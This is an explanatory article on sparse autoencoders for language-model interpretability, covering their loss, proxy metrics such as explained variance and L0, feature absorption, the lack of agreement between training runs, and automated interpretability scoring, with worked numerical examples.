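# Sparse autoencoder metrics and their gap to practical usefulness

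## What sparse autoencoders are and how their quality is judged

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, took up SAEs in 2023, hoping to split that internal state into parts a person could name, such as one unit for Arabic script and another for DNA sequences. Nobody knows which concepts a language model actually uses, so researchers can't check the units against a correct list. They have had to judge SAEs by scores that a computer can calculate, and it is unclear whether those scores reflect how useful an SAE is in practice.

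### Activations and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector. The length of this vector is the layer's dimension. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that several early SAE papers used, the main activation vector has 512 numbers.

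Interpreting the numbers one at a time, as "neurons" that each have their own meaning, mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had offered an explanation a year earlier. If each concept a model uses, called a *feature*, is a direction in activation space, then the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with d. A model can therefore hold far more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, an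 arrangement called *superposition*.

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour, a false reading called interference. A network can filter out interference when few features are present at once, but when several are, the false readings add up and more than one combination of features could have produced the same vector.

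Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this carries over to real networks. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost as the square of the number of active features, so packing many features into a layer is practical only when few are active at once.

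### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If superposition is right, the activation vector is a compressed record and the task is to unpack it. An SAE does this in two steps. Write x for the activation vector. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E, adds a bias a, and sets every negative result to zero (the operation called ReLU):

c = ReLU(Ex + a)

The vector c is longer than x, often many times longer. Each entry is the activation of one *latent*, a unit of the SAE. The decoder then rebuilds x from the latents:

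x̂ = Dc + b

Each column of the matrix D is the direction that one latent writes, and b is another bias. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The left-hand part is the squared reconstruction error, and the right-hand part is a sparsity penalty on the m latent activations, with a weight α that the researcher chooses. The directions in D have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. Later architectures enforce sparsity in other ways, but the two aims are still accurate reconstruction and sparse activations.

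The papers that introduced SAEs to language models also call these units "features". It is clearer to use "feature" for something the language model supposedly has and "latent" for the SAE unit that may correspond to it.

To see what the penalty does, suppose an SAE with five latents and zero biases encodes the three-dimensional activation x = (1.2, 1.6, 0.5).

| Latent | Encoder weights | Result before ReLU | Activation | Direction written |
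|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | −0.4 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1, 0) | −0.8 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 0, −1) | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 0, −1) |

Two latents are active, with activations 2.0 and 0.5. The decoder computes 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), which is exactly x. The reconstruction error is therefore zero, and the loss is just the sparsity penalty, which is α times the sum of the activations. With α = 0.1, that is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25.

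Other codes would also reproduce x exactly. For example, latents 1, 2 and 3 could fire at 1.2, 1.6 and 0.5, but the penalty would be 0.33. With five directions in three dimensions, infinitely many codes have zero reconstruction error, so reconstruction error alone gives no reason to prefer any of them.

A large penalty can also favor leaving out a latent that exact reconstruction needs. Suppose only latent 4 fires. The reconstruction loses the third coordinate, for an error of 0.25, and the total loss at α = 0.1 is 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the exact code. At α = 1, the lossy code has the lower loss, 2.25 compared with 2.5. Whether latent 3 is used to represent this token therefore depends on the α the researcher chose. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token, and a higher α generally lowers it.

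### The 2023 papers and the hope behind them

An interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge introduced the idea of applying SAEs to superposition, and two papers in the autumn of 2023 made it popular. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two Pythia models. On an automated test, their latents scored as more interpretable than neurons, random directions and the components that standard statistical methods extract, although the advantage had nearly vanished by the last layer. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a one-layer model and decomposed its 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in their main run. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which one of the latents fired, but only 0.13% of the model's training tokens. A blinded annotator (one of the authors) scored latents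 and neurons for interpretability on a rubric where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

The larger hope was about safety. Elhage and colleagues had argued that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers make claims about everything the model might do, such as that it contains no mechanism for deliberate deception, and would help them catch "unknown unknowns". Cunningham and colleagues call this enumerative safety and describe it as a dream. SAEs seemed suited to it because they need no labels, and researchers can't label examples of a danger they haven't thought of. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that older methods require a researcher to say in advance which property to look for. Dictionary learning, the family of techniques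 that includes SAEs, drops that requirement.

### Judging an SAE without an answer key

Cunningham and colleagues defined a good SAE by assuming that every activation vector is a sparse combination of unknown true directions. A good SAE has, for each true direction, a latent that points almost the same way. This criterion is clear, but nobody can apply it to a language model because doing so requires already knowing the directions the SAE is supposed to find.

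The true directions may not even be a well-defined set. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and committed to none. When Cunningham and colleagues varied α, they found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no "knee" in the curve to mark a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists, but cautioned that confirming it would take many more experiments.

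Most machine learning models can easily be judged by their error on held-out data. Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent measure for SAEs but found none satisfactory. One candidate was the total information needed to describe both the SAE and the data, but SAEs with hundreds of latents firing per token could score better on it than much sparser ones. They instead inspected latents by hand, counted how often each one fired, checked the reconstruction error, and experimented on toy models where they knew the correct answer.

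Researchers have since relied mainly on *proxy metrics*, easily computed scores that stand in for the quality they care about. Some, such as reconstruction error and L0, come directly from training and need only the SAE and a stock of activations, so a researcher can compare dozens of SAEs in an afternoon. But an SAE can score perfectly on these metrics without offering any insight. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation vector its own latent. One latent would fire per token and the reconstruction would be exact, but the result would have no structure worth studying.

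Another score, called the automated interpretability score, uses a second language model. This model reads passages on which a latent fires, writes a description of the latent, and uses the description to predict whether or how strongly the latent will fire on new passages. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. It comes closer to what people mean by "interpretable", but it is still a proxy, because an accurate description of when a latent fires may not help with any practical task.

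Showing that an SAE is useful requires a *downstream task*, one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging harmful requests. It also requires a *baseline*, a simpler method applied to the same task. An SAE-based detector that is right 90% of the time is an improvement if the best alternative is right 80% of the time, but not if a ten-year-old method is right 95% of the time.

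*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes four kinds of success that are easy to confuse. An SAE might recover the underlying structure, have latents with accurate descriptions, identify variables that the model actually computes with, or help with a task. None of these guarantees another. Even usefulness varies with the task. For example, latents that track which language a text is in help with steering a model's output into French, but they get in the way when a search engine should match documents across languages.

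### Linear probes and k-sparse probes

The usual baseline is a *linear probe*. A researcher collects examples with and without some property, records the model's activations on them, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. Suppose the property is "this text is about law" and the trained probe adds the first two coordinates, subtracts 2, and answers yes if the result is positive. For the activation (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), the result is 0.8, so the answer is yes. A probe that may use every coordinate is called dense.

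A *k-sparse probe* uses at most k units. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained such probes on neurons for more than 100 properties in seven models. Finding the best k units among thousands is computationally hard in general, so researchers commonly rank the units by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, and keep the top k. With an SAE, the units are latents. In the example above, latent 4 might average 1.9 on legal text and 0.1 elsewhere, while latent 3 averages about 0.5 on both. A 1-sparse probe would then consist of latent 4 and a cut-off of, say, 1. This probe performs almost as well as the dense one if the SAE has gathered the concept into one latent, but much worse if the concept is spread over forty.

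Both kinds of probe depend on the examples used to build them. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a probe for politicians may find a unit for people in general if the negative examples are random words, or a unit for politics in general if they are only the names of non-politicians. The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that a probe for cats built from the contexts researchers happened to think of is biased towards those contexts and may miss cats as metaphor. If a probe has many false alarms but few misses, its unit may be broader than the intended concept, while the reverse pattern may mean the unit is narrower.

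A k-sparse probe can serve as a proxy metric or as a practical test, depending on what the SAE is compared with. Gao and colleagues ran one-latent probes on 61 labelled tasks, largely to find out which SAEs were better. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use probes with one, two or five latents for a similar purpose and class the test as diagnostic. Comparing SAEs with each other shows which has isolated familiar concepts more cleanly, but not whether someone with a classification problem should use an SAE at all. Lamsiyah and colleagues insist that answering that question requires a comparison with a supervised probe on the original activations, given matched information.

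Comparisons with probes can miss what SAEs might be good at. Every probe needs a labelled concept, whereas SAEs were meant to find concepts that nobody had labelled. An SAE could lose to a dense probe at spotting legal text and still find a concept no one would have thought to probe for. But the proxy metrics, reconstruction error and L0, don't measure discovery either. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most work on improving SAEs has nonetheless measured mainly whether reconstruction gets better at a given sparsity. Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised SAE research in 2025 after comparing SAEs with probes on a practical task. Improving scores on the proxy metrics is worthwhile only if a better score means a more useful SAE.

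## Reconstruction error and sparsity

Researchers train SAEs to reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents, so the obvious way to score an SAE is to measure its reconstruction error and sparsity. Through 2024, they reported better scores for one new design after another. But distorting an SAE's latents can improve its scores, and two SAEs with nearly the same scores can have mostly different latents.

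### Explained variance, L0 and loss recovered

Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared distance between an activation vector x and its reconstruction x̂, averaged over many tokens. The raw number means little on its own, because activation vectors are much longer in some models and layers than in others. Gao and colleagues therefore divide it by the error of a trivial guess that always gives the average activation. Explained variance is 1 minus that ratio. Writing x̄ for the average activation:

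explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 4 from their mean, and the SAE's average squared error is 1, the explained variance is 75%. Perfect reconstruction gives 100%, and always guessing the mean gives 0%.

The sparsity score, L0, only counts active latents. It takes no account of how strongly they fire or which ones they are.

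Explained variance treats all errors of the same size alike, although a small error in one direction may change the language model's output more than a large error in another. Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and check how well it still predicts text. They measure this by cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. "Loss recovered" puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100%:

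loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Here L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace the activation, which is called zero ablation.

### Why 98.2% and 10% describe the same SAE

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to) five-sixths of the way through the network. The SAE scored 98.2% on the zero-ablation measure, but when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

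Both figures are correct because they put the same increase in loss on different scales. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the earlier layers have computed from the text, so the model predicts very badly and L_zero is very high. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0 and zeroing raises it to 12.0. An SAE that recovers 98.2% of that range would have a loss of 2.18. Even an SAE that raised the loss to 3.0, a severe deterioration, would score 90%.

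The compute figure compares the same 0.18 gap with the progress language models make in training. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a developer might need ten times the compute to reduce loss from 2.18 to 2.0. Gao and colleagues consider this the more natural comparison and give the 98.2% only in a footnote. It is also more relevant for anyone hoping to list everything a model might do, because whatever the SAE left out took a great deal of training to learn.

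### The trade-off curve and the designs of 2024

Training the same kind of SAE at several sparsity settings produces a curve of reconstruction error against L0. The error falls as L0 rises because more active latents can describe each activation in more detail. To claim that a new design is better, researchers usually show that its curve is lower, meaning that it has less error at the same L0.

Width, the total number of latents, also affects the curve. A wider SAE has more latents to choose from for each token, so it can reach a lower error without using more of them at once. Gao and colleagues warn that this makes it unfair to compare MSE across widths.

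It is also unclear how low the error should go. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results includes a term that doesn't shrink as the SAE gets wider. At 32 active latents per token, that term is about 20% of the variance. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, in which case even an ideal SAE would leave part of the variance unexplained. A researcher with an explained variance of 75% therefore can't tell how much of the remaining 25% matters.

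In the original ReLU design, the sparsity penalty is proportional to the size of the activations, so training makes them too small. This weakness is called shrinkage. Suppose one latent should fire with strength 2 along a direction of length 1. If it fires at c, the loss is (2 − c)² + αc, where α is the weight of the penalty. The loss is lowest at c = 2 − α/2. With α = 1, the latent fires at 1.5 instead of 2, so the reconstruction is too short.

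Gated SAEs, introduced in spring 2024, addressed this by using one part of the encoder to determine whether a latent fires and another to estimate how strongly (Shu, Wu et al., 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). The penalty applies only to the first part, so it no longer pulls down the estimated strength.

TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models in June 2024, have no sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. Gao and colleagues reported that TopK SAEs trade off reconstruction error against sparsity better than ReLU SAEs, by a margin that grew with scale, and about as well as Gated SAEs.

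JumpReLU SAEs followed in July. Each latent has its own learned threshold, and activations below it become zero while those above it pass through unchanged. The penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths, which avoids shrinkage. Because a count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used an approximate one in *Jumping Ahead*. They claimed lower error than both Gated and TopK SAEs at a given sparsity on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model.

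BatchTopK, from December 2024, relaxes the rule that every token gets exactly k latents. It pools a batch of B tokens and keeps the B × k largest activations among them (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*). A complicated token can then use more latents than a simple one. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the pooling, so a token's result doesn't depend on the rest of its batch.

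A small example shows the differences. Suppose three latents have encoder outputs of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3 on one token and 1.8, 1.1 and 0.9 on another.

| Rule | Activations on first token | Activations on second token | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 3 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0.5, 0 | 1.8, 1.1, 0 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1.9, 0.4 and 0.4 | 2.0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 1.1, 0.9 | 2 |
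| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0, 0 | 1.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 2 |

These designs improved the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Researchers had to test separately whether the designs also made latents more useful, for example in probes.

Even at a fixed point on the curve, SAEs can differ in what they preserve. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this with a case of two tokens, each lying along its own direction. Two reconstructions get the strength of a different token wrong by the same amount. They have equal MSE and equal L0, but a linear readout that depends on one of the directions works better with the reconstruction that gets the token along that direction right.

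Deshpande then trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, in which one SAE of each pair had an added loss term that rewards preserving linear readouts. In three pairs, the added term reduced the distortion of those readouts by 10.6 to 11.4%, while reconstruction error changed by less than half a percent. However, the modified SAEs did worse on a test of whether GPT-2 could still identify which person a sentence refers to, and in a pair trained on a Pythia model, probes that used only a few latents did no better.

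### Feature absorption

The sparsity objective can also reward an SAE for making its latents less faithful to the concepts they seem to represent. This happens when one concept implies another. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" is also a word starting with S.

Suppose the general concept ("starts with S") occurs alone on 20% of tokens and together with the specific concept ("short") on another 10%. The specific concept never occurs without the general one. Let the two correspond to perpendicular unit vectors g and s, so that the activation is g on the first group and g + s on the second.

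The natural solution is to have one latent for each concept. Alternatively, the specific latent can output the sum of the two directions, g + s, while the general latent stays off whenever the specific one fires.

| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Active latents, separate | Active latents, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| General concept alone | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Both concepts | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 70% | 0 | 0 |
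| Average L0 | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both solutions reconstruct every activation exactly. The encoder can easily implement the merged one. If the general latent's encoder direction is g − s, its output is 1 on the activation g and 1 − 1 = 0 on g + s. The merged solution scores better because it has the same error and a lower L0.

A penalty on the size of activations also favors merging. If every decoder direction has length 1, the merged latent needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, to reconstruct g + s. The average sum of activations is then 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.41, or about 0.34, which is still less than 0.4. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but merging lets it use another latent, within its limit of k, to reduce error elsewhere.

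Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this fault feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They also proved that the sparsity cost falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of the general direction. In their version, which doesn't fix the length of the decoder directions, the cost in this example is 0.4 − 0.1δ, where δ is the fraction taken over. Training can therefore move towards absorption in small steps. In a synthetic test, their SAE recovered four known features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only alongside another.

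In the example, the general latent now misses a third of the tokens where its concept is present. A researcher who checks the latent by reading passages where it fires would find nothing wrong, because the concept is present in all of them. The errors are in passages where it fails to fire, which the researcher has no reason to read. Chanin and colleagues point out that this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to track bias or deceptive behaviour.

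"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in real models using a task with a known answer, identifying the first letter of a word. Its main tests used Gemma-2-2B and the SAEs Google DeepMind released for it. For each letter, it trained a linear probe on the activations and found the latent that best matched the probe. No SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, these latents tended to be right when they fired but missed many words. With a high L0, they caught more words but also fired more often on words that began with other letters.

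One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short", even though the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

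Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used that contribution. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The specific latent therefore contained the general concept, and the model's spelling depended on that concept.

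They measured this with an absorption rate. Among the words the probe gets right, it is the share on which none of the letter's main latents activate and one other latent clearly carries the information. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Llama and Qwen models. The rate rose with width and sparsity. Tuning either setting reduced absorption somewhat but did not remove it.

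The measure relies on cut-offs that the researchers chose by inspecting examples, and it works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to other tokens. It also ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or where the main latent still fires weakly, so Chanin and colleagues think it underestimates the problem. First letters are unusually clear-cut concepts, and the rate for something like harmful intent could be quite different. But the incentive for absorption exists wherever one concept implies another.

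Sparsity also encourages two related faults. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. For example, an SAE may have separate latents for commas and full stops but none for punctuation as a whole. In feature composition, one latent represents a combination such as "red triangle" even though the model treats colour and shape as independent. Both faults become more common as SAEs get wider. When Leask and colleagues doubled an SAE's width, only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts, according to Bussmann and colleagues.

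### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training objective to remove much of the incentive for absorption. Their Matryoshka SAEs arrange the latents in a fixed order. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors at five sizes.

To see why this helps, suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one. On the word "short", the first group must reconstruct g + s without the specific latent. If the general latent fires, the remaining squared error is 1. If absorption has turned it off, the error is 2. Absorption therefore increases the first group's error on 10% of tokens, which can outweigh the gain in sparsity. This pressure doesn't apply between two latents in the same group, so some absorption can remain.

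On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, Bussmann and colleagues compared their design with BatchTopK:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Training took about 50% longer with five nested sizes. The change lowered explained variance because absorption had been helping BatchTopK to reconstruct more with the same number of latents. A researcher who chose between these two SAEs by their position on the trade-off curve would pick the one with almost ten times the absorption rate.

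The loss in reconstruction also harmed the language model's predictions less than the variance figures would lead one to expect. At higher L0, Gemma predicted text about equally well with either SAE's reconstructions. Bussmann and colleagues caution that their evidence is mostly from automated measures, which may not reflect how useful the latents are to a person analysing a model.

### Latents that fire on many tokens

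L0 is an average over tokens, so it also doesn't show how firing is distributed across latents. A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it fires, and L0 is the sum of these frequencies over all latents. At a fixed width, an L0 penalty therefore controls only the mean frequency, not the spread.

An SAE with 1,000 latents and an L0 of 20 could have every latent fire on 2% of tokens, or it could have ten latents fire on every token while the other 990 fire on about 1% each. The L0 penalty is the same in both cases, but whether the ten constant latents fire gives no information about which concepts are present.

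Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs develop latents that fire very often, and that many of these seem uninterpretable. They persist because they help with reconstruction and L0 does not specifically discourage them. Other latents are dead, meaning they never fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without preventive measures, although they reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE.

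Smith and colleagues changed the JumpReLU penalty so that it grows faster for frequent latents. If f is a latent's firing frequency and f₀ is a scale that the researcher sets, the penalty for that latent is proportional to

f + f²/f₀

For latents that fire much less often than f₀, the squared term is tiny, so the penalty is almost the ordinary one. At firing rates above f₀, the squared term dominates. With f₀ at 10%, the evenly spread SAE in the example has a total penalty of 24, compared with about 121 for the SAE with ten constant latents.

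In SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on chat data from Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty removed most of the high-frequency latents and left the rest of the distribution largely unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty at the same L0, but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

The penalty is ad hoc because it targets a symptom whose cause is unexplained. Superposition doesn't imply that features must be rare, or that 10% is the right frequency at which to start penalizing latents. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that frequent latents may represent meaningful directions that nobody has interpreted yet, in which case removing them makes the SAE worse. They add that training might split one frequent, uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to understand. They had not tested the new SAEs on probing or steering, and were unsure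 whether the change was an improvement overall.

### Disagreement between training runs

If an SAE recovers the features that a language model uses, a second training run should recover them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

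Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They used an algorithm that assigns each latent in one SAE a unique partner in the other, making the average similarity between partners as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both procedures chose the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

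Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Agreement decreased as SAEs got wider and increased with longer training. The share of latents with a match rose only slowly as more SAEs were trained. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight.

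Many of the unmatched latents had accurate descriptions, though their interpretability scores were lower on average. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner in the other SAE was almost unrelated. A single training run therefore misses many latents that a researcher would have found interesting, which is a problem for using an SAE to list everything a model represents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides one useful way to divide up activation space, not the definitive list of a model's features.

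In their experiments, ReLU and Gated SAEs agreed across seeds more than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared across seeds, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs. So although the move from ReLU to TopK improved reconstruction at a given L0, it made individual latents less reproducible. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training, which is meant to reduce absorption, doesn't guarantee the same latents from run to run either.

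Training runs that disagree on individual latents may still be learning the same regions of activation space, with different directions within them. In its review of earlier work, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small regions that recur across seeds. If runs do share these regions, the SAE as a whole would be more trustworthy than the 30% figure suggests, but this would be of little help in interpreting a particular latent.

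Ghosh and colleagues studied how much data an SAE needs. They trained four kinds of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction often came close to the 500-million-token result with a small fraction of the data. However, they measured it by loss recovered relative to zero ablation, a scale on which even poor reconstructions look good, so some of that closeness may be due to the measure. More data did not consistently reduce absorption.

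The latents took much longer to stabilize. The table shows the share of latents in Gemma-2-2B SAEs that matched those in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens, by Paulo and Belrose's standard.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Some of this gap comes from the strict cut-off. Even at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder procedures gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK latents, but the two latents in a pair usually pointed in noticeably different directions. Their descriptions could also differ completely. In one moderately similar pair of ReLU latents, one responded to medical terms and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

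These percentages may also be too high. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same position in both SAEs, which would be unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. If the runs started from the same weights, SAEs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

More data may not be enough to make SAEs trained from different seeds learn the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs converge on the same latents as the training data grows if the objective has a single best set of latents and training finds it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to a failure to meet these conditions, because the SAE loss has many local optima and the initial weights determine which one training reaches.

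## Automated interpretability scores

The automated interpretability score measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent fires. Unlike reconstruction error and L0, it depends on whether anyone can tell what a latent responds to. But the score can be high for an SAE whose most frequently active latents nobody understands, and even for an SAE trained on the activations of an untrained network.

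### From activations to a score

OpenAI researchers first developed the procedure for neurons. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and then score the descriptions. Researchers soon applied the same idea to latents. The open-source version that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built for *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* works as follows:

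1. Run the language model and the SAE over a large body of text, and record where each latent fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
2. Pick passages on which the latent fires. They took 40 passages of 32 tokens each, and marked the tokens that activated the latent and how strongly.
3. Ask a language model, called the explainer, for a short description of what the marked tokens have in common. For a latent that fired in phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", the description mentioned words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.
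4. Give the description and some new passages to another model, the scorer, and have it predict where the latent fires.
5. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The main variants differ in the last two steps. Bills and colleagues use *simulation* scoring, in which the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 if the two are unrelated. Paulo and colleagues introduced two other methods. In *detection* scoring, the scorer judges only whether a whole passage activates the latent, and the score is the share of right answers. In *fuzzing*, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

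Paulo and colleagues argue that yes-or-no answers capture most of what matters, because a latent is inactive on nearly all tokens. These answers also cost less. Scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, would cost about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. That form needs token probabilities, which the providers of leading closed models don't reveal. Simulating one token at a time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $219,000.

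Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and agree with human judgment about as well. The rank correlation with human ratings of 81 descriptions was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. A description that names the right token but the wrong context tends to score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

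### One latent scored on ten texts

EleutherAI, the research group behind this version, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer describes it too broadly, as "the word *stop*". The table shows how the scorer might do on ten invented texts. For simplicity, the example uses only the highest token activation in each text, whereas real simulation scoring would use every token.

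| Text | Real activation | Simulated activation | Detection answer | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't stop the music | 10 | 10 | yes | yes |
| They won't stop calling | 9 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Please don't stop now | 8 | 10 | yes | yes |
| It won't stop raining | 7 | 10 | yes | yes |
| We won't quit | 2 | 0 | no | no |
| The bus stop is closed | 0 | 10 | yes | no |
| Stop at the corner | 0 | 10 | yes | no |
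| She painted the fence | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| Lunch is at noon | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| The river froze | 0 | 0 | no | yes |

The detection score is 70%, and the simulation score is 0.62. With the more accurate description "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*", the scorer would also get the bus stop and corner examples right, which would raise detection to 90% and simulation to 0.97.

If we replace those two texts with random ones that don't contain "stop", the broad description also scores 90% and 0.97, the same as the accurate one. The two descriptions get different scores only if the test includes texts that use "stop" in other contexts, and randomly chosen text rarely does. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to select the non-activating passages.

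One remedy is to write such texts on purpose. OpenAI reported in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions using the activations. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an agent that proposes competing descriptions and tests them on controlled prompts. The agent's descriptions are better than those from a single attempt.

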